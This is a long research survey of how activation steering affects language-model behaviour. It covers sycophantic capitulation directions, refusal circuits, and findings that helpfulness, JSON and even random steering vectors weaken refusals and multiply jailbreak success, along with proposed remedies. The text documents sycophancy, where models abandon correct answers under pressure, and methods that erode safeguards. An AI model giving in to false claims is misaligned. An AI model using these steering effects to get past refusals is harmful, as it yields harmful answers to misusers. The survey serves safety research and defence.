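The correlation across models is more persuasive, and it makes sense that giving in to one person resembles giving in to three. But both cases involve pressure to accept a false claim, so the correlation gives little reason to expect the same subspace to control JSON formatting or answers to harmful requests.

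### A failed search for a capitulation direction

A compliance direction that matters in practice should help predict when a model will give in. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B. They asked the models trivia questions, objected to the answers in one of four scripted ways, and asked again. After a correct first answer, Qwen switched to a wrong one 41.8% of the time and Llama 43.1%.

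Qwen switched its answer in 49.7% of cases when the user only asked whether it was sure, and in 37.7% when the user said the answer was upsetting. For Llama, the figures were 37.8% and 52.4%. A general tendency to comply would not by itself explain why the two models responded in opposite ways.

Aamir and Bin Adil then compared activations from just before the second answer, subtracting those from cases where the model held firm from those where it gave in. They scored the resulting direction by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random case of giving in above a random case of holding firm; guessing scores 0.5. In a pilot with Qwen, the direction scored 0.81 on the examples used to compute it but 0.53 on new questions. With more data, the best scores on new questions were 0.582 for Qwen and 0.548 for Llama, both below the 0.70 minimum the researchers had set in advance for a usable direction.

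The pilot had only 52 examples, and each activation in Qwen has 1,536 numbers. At that ratio, a difference of averages can separate almost any two groups, even groups assigned at random. The method itself worked, since it perfectly distinguished prompts that contained an objection from prompts that didn't on unseen questions. Any claim to have found a compliance direction from a few dozen examples should come with a test on new prompts.

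This conflicts less with the earlier findings on agreement than it might seem to. Vennemeyer and colleagues identified agreement in text that already contained the model's response, which is easier than predicting what a model is about to say. They also used larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters. Aamir and Bin Adil acknowledge that a direction might emerge in larger models, and that the signal might be in particular attention heads. But the two models they studied have no usable capitulation direction to compare with the refusal direction.

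### The circuits behind refusal and sycophancy

A vector can change a behaviour without being what normally produces it. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, examined this for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They took a direction for each behaviour and measured how far the activation extended along it, a number they call the coordinate. A circuit is a set of connections between a model's components that does a particular job. The reconstruction circuit is the set of earlier connections that produce the coordinate, and the transmission circuit is the set of later connections that turn a change in the coordinate into different words.

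Steering can succeed without revealing how the model normally arrives at the behaviour, just as someone can warm a house by turning the thermostat by hand even if the thermometer is disconnected. The reconstruction circuit is like the wiring from the thermometer to the thermostat, and the transmission circuit is like the wiring from the thermostat to the boiler.

The reconstruction circuit for refusal was small. After the researchers suppressed the refusal direction, 699 of 260,956 connections recovered nearly all of the refusal coordinate. In another test, they disabled a larger set of 3,000 connections, and the average log-odds of refusal on harmful prompts fell from 4.9 to −9.7, or from near-certain refusal to almost none. Restoring only the refusal coordinate brought the log-odds back to 4.1, reversing 94.2% of the drop.

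For sycophancy, the researchers told the model either to be sycophantic or not to be, and measured how much the instruction changed its preference between a sycophantic answer and a normal one. They then replaced parts of the sycophantic run's activations with values from the other run.

| Part of the activation replaced | Share of the preference change removed |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy coordinate only | 29.7% |
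| Everything except the coordinate | 48.5% |
| Whole activation | 80.8% |

Steering along the same direction still roughly halved the model's sycophancy score, from 80.2 to 38.7, and about 3,000 later connections carried nearly all of the effect. However, much of the instruction's normal influence does not pass through this direction.

The 94.2% and 29.7% figures come from quite different tests, so they don't show that refusal has one dimension and sycophancy has several. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu had chosen the refusal connections for their effect on the refusal coordinate, so restoring that coordinate was always likely to repair most of the damage. The sycophancy test started from a natural change in the instructions, which alters much more of the activation. A fairer comparison would replace the refusal coordinate of a harmful prompt with that of a harmless one. The researchers warn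 that their result doesn't show that natural refusal is one-dimensional. The sycophancy result is still good evidence that a working steering vector can miss most of a behaviour. The study treats each behaviour separately, so it doesn't establish how much circuitry the behaviours share.

### How separate directions can both affect refusal

Models probably have several compliance directions rather than one. Researchers have found shared directions mostly between closely related cases, such as two kinds of agreement or two kinds of social pressure. None of these studies identifies a single direction that covers format rules, agreement with users and harmful requests.

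This is less reassuring than it sounds. Later layers combine information from many directions, so two directions can have nothing in common and still influence the same decision. Suppose an activation has two numbers, one for how harmful a request looks (h) and one for how strongly the model is inclined to please the user (p), and the model refuses whenever

h − p > 1

A blunt harmful request has h = 3 and p = 0, so h − p = 3 and the model refuses. If the user insists and p rises to 2.5, h − p falls to 0.5 and the model answers. Either number can change whether the model refuses, even though the two axes are at right angles. If someone then steers against sycophancy and lowers p by 1, the model still refuses the blunt request and now also refuses the request with pressure, because h − p rises to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A test that used only blunt requests would miss this effect on safety.

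Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, found a similar pattern in three Qwen3.5 models. They trained the models on sycophantic answers while adding a sycophancy vector to the activations. Because the vector already pushes the model towards such answers, training changes the weights less, and the model should be less sycophantic once the vector is removed. In the largest model, sycophancy was 62.0% lower than after ordinary training on the same answers, but refusal of direct harmful requests rose by only 2.1% in relative terms. Refusal fell in the smallest model, and random vectors sometimes did as well or better.

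The researchers then repeated the same harmful requests with an added line urging the model to comply. Ordinary training on sycophantic answers had substantially weakened refusal under this pressure. In the largest model, applying the vector during training made refusal 41.1% higher in relative terms, recovering about 95% of the loss. These figures come from selected training runs, so they may somewhat overstate the benefit. A seventh of the examples used to find the vector also involved harmful requests, so it did not purely represent sycophancy. Even so, the difference between the two tests is large, and sycophancy plausibly matters most when a prompt encourages the model to please the user.

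Separate directions may also have similar effects because they act on the same later computation, as the refusal directions that Joad and colleagues compared seem to do. Compliance directions might work the same way. Some sycophancy vectors point partly away from the refusal direction, which would let them weaken it more directly.

A developer who tests a new vector only on blunt harmful requests could miss all this, because the model may refuse those requests by a wide margin both before and after steering, even if it now takes much less pressure from the user to change its answer.

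## Steering for helpfulness and its effect on harmful requests

Steering a model to be more helpful can make it answer harmful requests more often, even when the vector is unrelated to refusal. The size of the effect seems to depend heavily on how the researchers tuned the vector. In one study, steered models answered plain harmful requests they had previously refused. In another, they still refused most plain requests but became much easier to jailbreak.

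### Two vectors from harmless data

In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) took the position of a developer who wants a more useful model and does not want to weaken its safeguards. To try to reduce over-refusal, they built a compliance vector from harmless questions, each paired with a willing answer and a refusal. They also followed Stolfo and colleagues in building a JSON vector from requests with and without an instruction to answer in JSON. They used no harmful requests to build either vector.

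The JSON vector raised the share of outputs that were valid JSON, and the compliance vector made all three models refuse fewer harmless prompts. But some of the gains from compliance steering were tiny. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate on harmless prompts fell from 2% to 0%, and its win rate against a reference model's answers rose from 2.51% to 2.79%. Llama-2-7B's win rate rose more, from 0.31% to 4.67%.

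The researchers then sent each model 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and used a trained classifier to count the harmful answers.

| Model | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 16% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 2% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.25% | 25.5% | 15.5% |

For Llama-3-8B, the compliance vector raised the number of harmful answers from 8 to 154, far too large an increase to be due to chance. Using this vector would prevent about two refusals per hundred harmless requests but add more than 36 harmful answers per hundred harmful requests. The abstract of the ICML version of *Steering Externalities* lists vectors for truthfulness and reasoning among those that erode safeguards.

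Refusal rates on another set of harmful requests also fell after compliance steering, but the figures depend heavily on which automatic judge is used. Llama-3-8B's refusal rate fell from 25% to 11% under one judge and from 86% to 30% under another. The drop was large under both judges, so it is more certain that refusals fell than by how much.

### How much of the effect is built in

A weakness of the compliance result is that the vector points from refusals to willing answers, which makes it a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Xiong and colleagues adapted a method that other researchers had designed to make models refuse, and steered in the opposite direction. Arditi and colleagues had already shown that suppressing a refusal direction makes models answer harmful requests, so the rise in attack success is unsurprising.

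This refusal vector was derived only from harmless questions, but its effect carried over to harmful ones. This suggests that models use some of the same mechanisms to refuse both. A developer therefore can't assume that a vector derived from harmless examples will leave responses to harmful requests unchanged.

The choice of steering strength may also have enlarged the effect. Xiong and colleagues chose a strength that gave good answers to harmless questions and a low refusal rate on Llama-3-8B. They call this rate a harmless refusal rate but report measuring it on harmful questions. If they did, they partly selected for the behaviour they later reported as a side effect. They used the same strength on the other models, and Llama-3-8B had the largest increase in harmful answers.

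The JSON vector is a better test of whether a direction built for a harmless purpose can also make attacks succeed more often. The researchers tuned it to produce valid JSON, and neither of the two contrasting sets of examples behind it contains refusals. It still raised attack success about half to three quarters as much as the compliance vector did.

One possible reason that steering toward JSON weakens refusals is that refusals usually begin with words like "I'm sorry", while JSON begins with a brace or bracket. A vector that makes the brace more likely must make the apology less likely. If the format is the cause, a written instruction to answer in JSON might weaken refusals too, and researchers could check by comparing its effect with the vector's. They could also add a random vector of the same length to see whether any disturbance of that size would weaken refusals.

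The size of the JSON effect is also uncertain. On the other set of harmful requests, refusal rates in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B fell by 10, 2 and 15 percentage points according to one judge, but by only 4, 3 and 5 points according to the other. The first judge is a small classifier of rejections, and it may have missed some refusals because they were wrapped in JSON. The HarmBench result is harder to attribute to judging errors. Llama-2-7B gave 46 harmful answers with the JSON vector and none without it, so the errors would have to be both common and specific to JSON.

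### Steering combined with jailbreaks

Xiong and colleagues also ran an automated jailbreak method against the same models, with and without steering. It was already effective on its own.

| Model | Jailbreak only | With compliance vector | With JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 77% | 94.25% | 88.75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 71% | 81.25% | 79.5% |
| Gemma-7B | 71% | 93.5% | 90.25% |

They call steering a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks, which implies that the combination does more than the two separate effects would suggest. A rough calculation supports this for two of the three models. In Llama-3-8B, the exception, compliance steering cut the share of direct requests without a harmful answer from 98% to 61.5%, about 63% of its former level. If steering did the same to the 29% of requests on which the jailbreak alone failed, about 18% would remain, and attack success would be 82%.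 The actual figure was 81.25%, so the two effects look independent in this model. For Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the same calculation predicts attack success of about 81% and 78%, well below the observed 94.25% and 93.5%.

The comparisons with two other jailbreak methods used only 50 requests to Llama-2-7B. With one method, attack success rose from 10% to 20% under compliance steering and to 14% under JSON steering. With the other, it rose from 20% to 34% and 26%, respectively. The JSON vector added two harmful answers in the first comparison and three in the second, which could easily be chance. These results agree with the larger test but add little evidence.

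### The first words of an answer

Xiong and colleagues explain these results with an idea from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024). Safety training seems to act mostly on the first few tokens of a response. The model learns to open with a refusal, and after that opening it keeps refusing. If it opens with "Sure" instead, training has done much less to stop it from giving a harmful answer.

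Because each token depends on those before it, the probability of a whole response y to a request x can be split in two:

P(y | x) = P(first k tokens | x) × P(remaining tokens | x, first k tokens)

The researchers call the opening of a response the "refusal gate" and the model's tendency to continue as it began "autoregressive inertia". Suppose a model opens with a refusal 98% of the time and never gives a harmful answer after doing so. After any other opening, it gives a harmful answer 80% of the time. The overall rate of harmful answers is 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6%. If a steering vector reduces refusal openings to 55%, the rate rises to 0.45 × 0.8 = 36%, although the model behaves the same after each kind of opening. A small intervention during the opening could therefore greatly increase the rate of harmful answers.

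To test this, Xiong and colleagues took 125 harmful requests with harmful answers written by another model. At each token of those answers, they compared the original and steered models' probabilities for the next token. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence was highest over the first few tokens, then quickly fell and levelled off. This happened with both vectors, in both Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B.

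This fits the account but doesn't establish it. KL divergence measures how much the probabilities changed, not whether refusals became less likely. A JSON vector should change the first token of almost any answer, harmful or not. The divergence was especially large on harmful requests, which is better evidence, because the model was already unlikely to refuse harmless ones. A stronger test would be to steer only the first few tokens, then only the later ones, and compare the attack success rates.

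Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering also makes the model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. They projected activations from a late layer of Llama-3-8B onto two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. The compliance vector moved 60.8% of the harmful prompts to the harmless side, and the JSON vector moved 58.2%.

If steering stops models from recognising harmful requests, a detector like Latent Guard would probably miss them too, but the evidence that steering does this is weak. Adding a vector moves the activations of every prompt, including harmless ones, so the steered points are expected to shift. The researchers describe the plot as qualitative. The two vectors also moved almost equal shares of prompts across the line, yet the compliance vector produced nearly twice as many harmful answers in the same model, so crossing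 the line doesn't predict harmful answers very well.

Other researchers have since tried to make safety training affect more of the answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) attributes the problem to models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already written, and argues that this creates weaknesses beyond the opening. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models to make unsafe text less likely throughout a response. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression of unsafe answers was 9.0 on the paper's scale, compared with 3.3 after standard training. The models in *ShallowDefend* (2026) assess a request before deciding whether to answer, and the effect of safety training is spread over that assessment. If the first-words account is right, a vector that mainly changes the opening should do less damage to models trained in these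 ways.

### Steering against over-refusal

In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) asked whether steering could reduce over-refusal without changing other behaviour. They call this lack of side effects specificity and divide it into three kinds. General specificity means that the model still writes fluently and does as well on unrelated tasks, such as maths problems. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour is preserved, here the refusal of harmful requests. Robust specificity means that this related behaviour also holds under unfamiliar or adversarial conditions, such as jailbreaks.

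The researchers tested five steering methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. The simplest method subtracts average activations. Another takes its direction from a classifier, and two train the vector partly or wholly to make desired answers more likely. The last, partial orthogonalisation, finds a direction for over-refusal, removes part of its overlap with genuine refusal, and suppresses the rest. For the jailbreak test, they combined 100 harmful requests with 25 existing jailbreak prompts to make 2,500 cases. They measured safety as one minus the harm score from a model trained to detect harmful content.

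The results for the simplest method, difference in means, were typical:

| Model | Risky-sounding harmless requests answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

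Across all 20 combinations of method and model, safety on plain harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points, and the researchers report a significant drop in only four. Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20, by 5 to 30 points. General abilities mostly held up. The one clear exception was a trained vector that cut Qwen-7B's score on a general knowledge test from 0.62 to 0.33.

The percentages in the paper's text are larger because they are relative to the starting value. The paper reports that jailbreak robustness in Llama-8B falls by 35% to 55%. The upper figure is a fall from 0.55 to 0.25, which is 30 percentage points but 55% of the original score.

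A clinic that wants its model to discuss overdoses might steer Llama-8B using difference in means, then test it only on plain harmful requests. It would see safety fall by four points but miss that safety under jailbreaks had halved.

Goyal and Daumé III plotted the models' activations and found that harmful requests with a jailbreak lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful requests did. They use this to explain why a vector that shifts borderline requests towards an answer also shifts jailbroken requests. The plot shows only two dimensions, so a better direction that keeps the groups apart might exist, but none of the five methods found one.

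A similar problem appeared in a task unrelated to refusal. The researchers steered models to rely on a supplied passage over their own knowledge, such as one that named Duke instead of Arkansas as the 1994 college basketball champion. Steering with difference in means raised how often Llama-8B gave the passage's answer from 35% to 52%. Its accuracy without any passage barely changed, from 49% to 48%. But when the passage was about the wrong year's championship or another irrelevant fact, accuracy fell from 46% to 25%. The model had become more likely to use any passage it was given, relevant or not. Weak robustness may therefore be a general problem with steering, and jailbreaks may be one example.

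### Why the direct results differ

The two studies' results differ most on plain harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues' compliance vector raised Llama-3-8B's rate of harmful answers from 2% to 38.5%. Goyal and Daumé III used a slightly newer Llama-8B, and their worst method reduced its safety score from 0.97 to 0.87.

The tuning is the most likely reason. Goyal and Daumé III chose the steering strength that gave the largest gap between compliance with risky-sounding harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. Any setting that made the model answer many plain harmful requests would have scored badly. So they partly selected for the stability they reported, just as Xiong and colleagues may have partly selected for a loss of stability.

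Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses when the score is above 1. A plain harmful request scores 5, a harmful request with a jailbreak scores 1.5, and a harmless question about prop knives scores 1.3. A vector that lowers every score by 0.6 makes the model answer the knife question, as intended, but also the jailbreak. The model still refuses the plain harmful request, which now scores 4.4. A vector that lowers every score by 4.2 makes the model answer all three. On this view, both studies found the same weakness at different steering strengths. As steering gets stronger, the model answers harmful requests with jailbreaks before plain ones because their scores are closer to the threshold.

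Other differences probably matter too. Goyal and Daumé III intervened as narrowly as they could, to disturb the model as little as possible, while Xiong and colleagues intervened more widely. The studies also used different harmful requests and judges. The harmful examples that Goyal and Daumé III included when building their vectors seem to matter less. In Llama-8B with difference in means, safety on plain requests fell by 3 points without those examples and by 4 points with them.

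### Partial remedies

Xiong and colleagues tried to repair their compliance vector by building safety into it. Their safety-aware vector comes from a mixture of harmless requests with willing answers and harmful requests with refusals. They tested it on Llama-3-8B:

| Measure | No steering | Compliance vector | Safety-aware vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests refused | 2% | 0% | 1% |
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 4% | 36% | 5% |
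| Harmful answers with a jailbreak | 73% | 93% | 76% |

The new vector avoided almost all of the damage, but the test can't show whether it is still useful, because the unsteered model refused only 2% of harmless requests. A vector that did almost nothing would produce very similar results. A model with serious over-refusal would be a better test. The figures differ from those in the main experiment, where the compliance vector with a jailbreak reached 81.25%, so they presumably come from a different sample.

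Goyal and Daumé III had less success with a similar idea. Adding harmful requests paired with refusals made little difference to most methods. With difference in means, Llama-8B's safety under jailbreaks fell to 0.27 with or without them. With one of the trained vectors, adding these examples left safety at 0.36 instead of 0.23, but mainly because the model refused more. It answered only 22% of a harder set of harmless requests, compared with 43% before steering and 75% with the vector trained without the safety examples. Partial orthogonalisation did better, reducing over-refusal in all four models while safety under jailbreaks fell by 9 to 25 points, compared with 15 to 28 points for difference in means.

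Later remedies correct a steering vector after it has been built. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) searched for a single component whose removal restores refusals while preserving the vector's intended effect and limiting false refusals. The vectors targeted traits such as power-seeking and self-awareness. The table shows average attack success across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreak, three of which were not used in the search.

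| Model | No steering | Original vector | Corrected vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 2.3% |

Across the three models, the corrected vectors kept an average of 88% to 113% of the original vectors' intended effect. On borderline harmless prompts, they caused up to about four percentage points more false refusals than the original vectors. In both Qwen models, they reduced attack success below its level without steering. Removing a harmful side effect should at most return attack success to that level, so the corrected vectors apparently also push the models towards refusal, which the search explicitly rewarded.

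*OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a steering vector so that the model behaves like the steered model on harmless prompts and like the unsteered one on harmful prompts. The original vector, meant to make Qwen2.5-7B more willing to accept correction or shutdown, raised attack success on direct requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. The adjusted vector brought it below 28.7%. But every new vector needs its own adjustment, and the method may fail when the wanted and unwanted effects are hard to separate. For instance, if a vector makes the model answer in French, matching the unsteered model's refusals could pull it back towards English.

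*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) links the damage to overlap with the refusal direction, but Li and Kasneci recovered only part of the lost safety when they removed that direction from their vectors. These remedies help only operators like the clinic, because anyone who wants harmful answers can use the original vector. Such operators can also follow Xiong and colleagues' advice to attack their own steered model before deployment and again whenever they change the vector or its strength.

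### Larger and newer models

Most of these results come from models released in 2023 or 2024 with at most 8 billion parameters. Stronger safety training could well have made later models more resistant. Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model, at least in the narrow range of sizes tested. In Li and Kasneci's experiments, steering raised average attack success by 17.8 points in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 10.5 points in the 7-billion-parameter one.

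The most recent model in Xiong and colleagues' experiments is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI released in 2025. They tested it on only 50 requests and only with the compliance vector. Harmful answers to direct requests rose from none to three, an increase too small to show much. With the jailbreak, harmful answers rose from 31 to 42, which is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it answers, so steering could change its decision before it starts the answer.

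## Whether overlap with refusal explains the effect

Researchers have proposed two explanations for why steering can weaken refusal even when the vector has no obvious connection to refusal. The overlap explanation is that the vector points partly against the refusal direction, so adding it brings the model closer to answering every request. The disturbance explanation is that adding any vector with enough strength disrupts the computation behind refusals, whatever the vector's direction.

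Suppose a model scores each request by how far its activation extends along the refusal direction, and refuses when the score is above 4. Adding a vector changes the score by

change in score = length of the vector × its cosine similarity with the refusal direction

A plain harmful request scores 6. Adding a helpfulness vector of length 5, whose cosine similarity with the refusal direction is −0.3, lowers the score by 1.5 to 4.5, and the model still refuses. The same vector lowers the score of a disguised version of the request from 5 to 3.5, and the model answers it. Xiong and colleagues similarly describe their own results as a shrinking safety margin.

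Most of this vector is at right angles to the refusal direction and doesn't affect the score. That part has a length of √(5² − 1.5²), or about 4.8. If overlap is the whole explanation, that part is harmless, so a developer could make the vector safe by removing its component along the refusal direction, and could screen a new vector by computing its cosine with that direction. If disturbance is the explanation, the part at right angles matters more than the component along the refusal direction, and only tests of the steered model will reveal the damage.

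### Nine traits in six models

The best evidence for overlap comes from Li and colleagues, who steered six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters: Llama 2, Gemma and four sizes of Qwen2.5. For each model they built nine vectors, for traits such as sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. To build each vector, they had the model read multiple-choice questions twice, once with the answer that shows the trait and once with the opposite answer. They then sent the steered models 100 harmful requests, with and without two simple jailbreaks.

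On plain requests, steering typically changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak, the changes ranged from a fall of 50 points to a rise of 57, and some vectors raised the rate by more than 30 points. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally raised it, as one might guess, while those for coordinating with other AIs and for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it. Li and colleagues conclude that a trait's meaning doesn't explain its effect on safety. That may be too strong, because the usual refusal direction seems to represent mostly harm, so a vector towards bigoted answers might make the model represent any request as more harmful.

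Cosine similarity with the refusal direction predicted the effects much better. The researchers measured how fast attack success rose as they steered harder towards each trait, then fitted a straight line relating that rate to the trait vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The table shows R², the share of the variation in that rate between vectors that the line explains.

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreak A | Jailbreak B |
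|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Llama 7B | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Qwen 14B | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

Li and colleagues' main result is for jailbreak A, where cosine explained at least 85% of the variation in five models but almost none in the smallest, Qwen 3B. Under that jailbreak, steering changed Qwen 3B's attack success by only 1.4 points on average, so there was very little variation to explain. Cosine predicted the effects in Qwen 3B reasonably well in the other two conditions.

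The fitted lines were steeper in larger models. In Qwen 32B under jailbreak A, a 0.1 lower cosine was associated with about 19 more points of attack success per unit of steering strength, compared with fewer than 4 in Llama 7B. The researchers infer that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But a unit of strength may change the activations more in a larger model, because the vectors come from differences in activations whose size varies between models.

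Each line was also fitted to only nine vectors, which fell into two groups, one pointing with the refusal direction and one against it. A line can fit two groups very well even if cosine predicts nothing within either group.

Results on harmless requests separately support the overlap explanation. In the Qwen models, pushing harder along the self-awareness vector, which points against refusal, reduced false refusals. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights, which points towards refusal, sharply increased them. If the vectors worked only by disturbing the model, there would be no reason to expect one that makes it comply with harmful requests to also make it refuse fewer harmless ones.

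### Removing the overlap

To test whether overlap causes the damage, Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction and steered with the remainder. In the worked example, this restores the disguised request's score to 5, and the model refuses it again. If overlap were the full explanation, the effect on safety should vanish. Averaged over the three test conditions, the effect shrank by 11% in Qwen 3B and by 15% to 25% in the other models. In Qwen 14B under jailbreak A, the average change in attack success fell only from 20.6 points to 17.4.

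The later study by Li and Kasneci included the same test, with three traits and seven types of request, six of them jailbreaks. The table gives average attack success.

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Share of the rise undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 15% |

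Cosine can explain 85% of the variation even though the overlap accounts for so little of the effect. R² measures how well cosine predicts the differences between vectors, not how much of any vector's effect passes through the refusal direction.

Suppose a second direction also controls refusal, and every vector pushes equally hard against both directions. Attack success rises by 1 point for each unit of push against the usual direction and by 4 points for each unit against the second. A vector that pushes by 2 units then raises attack success by 2 + 8 = 10 points, and one that pushes by 5 units raises it by 5 + 20 = 25. The rise is always five times the push against the usual direction, so the two are perfectly correlated. But removing the push against the usual direction still leaves rises of 8 and 20 points, a reduction of only 20%.

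This is one of two explanations that Li and colleagues give. It is plausible because Wollschläger and colleagues and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) both report that several distinct directions can control refusal. The other explanation is that later layers may recreate the component that Li and colleagues removed. In both cases, the vector would still act on the model's refusal mechanism, but not only through the one direction they measured.

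The rest of the effect could also come from a general disturbance of the model's activations. The removal test can't rule this out, because removing the refusal component barely shortens the vector. At a cosine of −0.3 with the refusal direction, the vector keeps 95% of its length.

Li and Kasneci provide better evidence that disturbance is not the whole explanation. After removing a single direction from each vector, as the previous section described, they rescaled the vectors to their original length. The corrected vectors pushed the model as strongly as before but did far less damage. In a test on one vector, removing two, four or eight directions gave no better balance between safety and the trait than removing one.

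However, because their search also rewarded extra refusals, the corrections may have offset the weakening of refusal without removing its cause. The directions they removed for different traits in the same model had cosine similarities of 0.24 to 0.84, which suggests that the traits weaken refusal in related but not identical ways.

### What random vectors do

The most direct way to test for disturbance is to steer the model in a meaningless direction. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) used 1,000 random vectors to do this. Without steering, the models answered none of 100 harmful requests. With random vectors, harmful answers averaged 4.6% in Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8% in Qwen2.5-7B. The paper reports an overall range of 1% to 13%, depending on the model and the request. Steering had little effect on some kinds of request. Llama gave harmful answers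 to 13% of requests involving fraud or deception but only 0.1% of those for sexual content.

Judging errors probably don't explain these rates. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, and a human check of 100 answers that the judge had flagged as harmful found only six mistakes. The vectors didn't broadly damage the model either, since Llama's accuracy on a test of general knowledge fell by less than 1%. The exact rates are less certain, because an earlier version of the paper reported 10% for Qwen2.5-7B.

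Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder, most of them unrelated to safety. Steering with these features produced harmful answers 4.6% of the time on average, the same rate as with the random vectors, although the researchers applied the features at a different depth in the model. 817 of the features made Llama comply with at least one request, and the most effective, a feature for modal verbs, made it comply with 35.

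The paper gives two figures for how many features unlocked at least five requests: 353 in the text and 668 in a caption. The lower figure is more plausible because, among random vectors with the same average success rate, 387 unlocked at least five. The caption may come from the earlier version, which reported an average success rate of 11% for features.

The figure of 817 sounds alarming, but each feature had 100 chances to succeed. If every feature were equally disruptive, with an average success rate of 4.6%, at most about 9 in 1,000 should have failed on all 100 requests:

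0.954¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.009

In fact, 183 failed on all of them. Some features are therefore much more disruptive than others at the same strength. This is evidence against the simplest version of the disturbance explanation, which is that any strong push is enough to produce the effect.

To test for overlap, Korznikov and colleagues compared the 30 most harmful features with the refusal direction. The average cosine similarity was 0.027, and the seven most harmful features ranged from −0.022 to 0.024. Activations in this model contain 4,096 numbers, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in magnitude. The harmful features were about as unrelated to the refusal direction as random vectors are. The researchers conclude that simple alignment with the refusal direction isn't the main mechanism.

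They also found that a feature's success on one kind of request was a weak predictor of its success on another. This is hard to reconcile with the worked example, where a vector lowers every score by the same amount, so any vector strong enough to unlock the plain request, at 6, must also unlock the disguised one, at 5. Features that worked on resistant categories were somewhat more likely to work on easier ones, which partly fits the example. The researchers also report a more general attack derived from random vectors, which suggests that the successful random vectors have something in common.

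Their cosine test covered only the most harmful features, so it can't show whether cosine similarity predicts harm across all 1,000. It also used only one refusal direction, and a vector can evidently act on refusal without closely resembling another vector that does. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes two vectors with a cosine similarity of only 0.25 that both make a small model open its answer with the words it uses for refusals.

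A small cosine can also matter if the push is long enough. In the worked example, a vector of length 5 with a cosine of −0.02 subtracts only 0.1 from the score, but one of length 50 subtracts 1. Korznikov and colleagues used pushes whose length was a large fraction of the activation's, so even slight overlap may have had some effect.

### Reversing the push

Overlap and disturbance lead to different predictions about what happens when someone reverses a vector. For a moderate push, the change in a model's refusal score is roughly

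change in score ≈ aα + bα²

where α is the steering strength. The number a depends on how far the vector points along the direction in which the score changes fastest. The number b describes how the score curves along the vector. Overlap corresponds to aα, which changes sign when α does. Disturbance corresponds to bα², which has the same sign whichever way the vector points and grows faster as steering gets stronger.

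Suppose a = −0.5 and b = −0.25. At α = 1 the score falls by 0.75, and at α = −1 it rises by 0.25, so reversing the vector makes the model safer. At α = 4 the score falls by 6, and at α = −4 it still falls by 2. The vector therefore looks like a case of overlap when α is small in magnitude and more like a case of disturbance when α is large.

Li and colleagues found that reversing their vectors roughly reversed the effects on attack success, as we would expect if overlap with refusal explains them. Li and Kasneci's results varied by model. The table shows the change in attack success under one automated jailbreak at the greatest strength they tested, averaged over three traits.

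| Model | Steering away from the traits | Steering towards the traits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −17.1 points | +19.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +23.6 points | +29.9 points |

Half the difference between the two columns roughly estimates the part of the effect that reverses, and half their sum estimates the part that doesn't. For Qwen, these are about 18 points and 1 point, so the effect looks almost entirely like overlap. For Llama, they are about 3 and 27 points, so the effect looks much more like disturbance.

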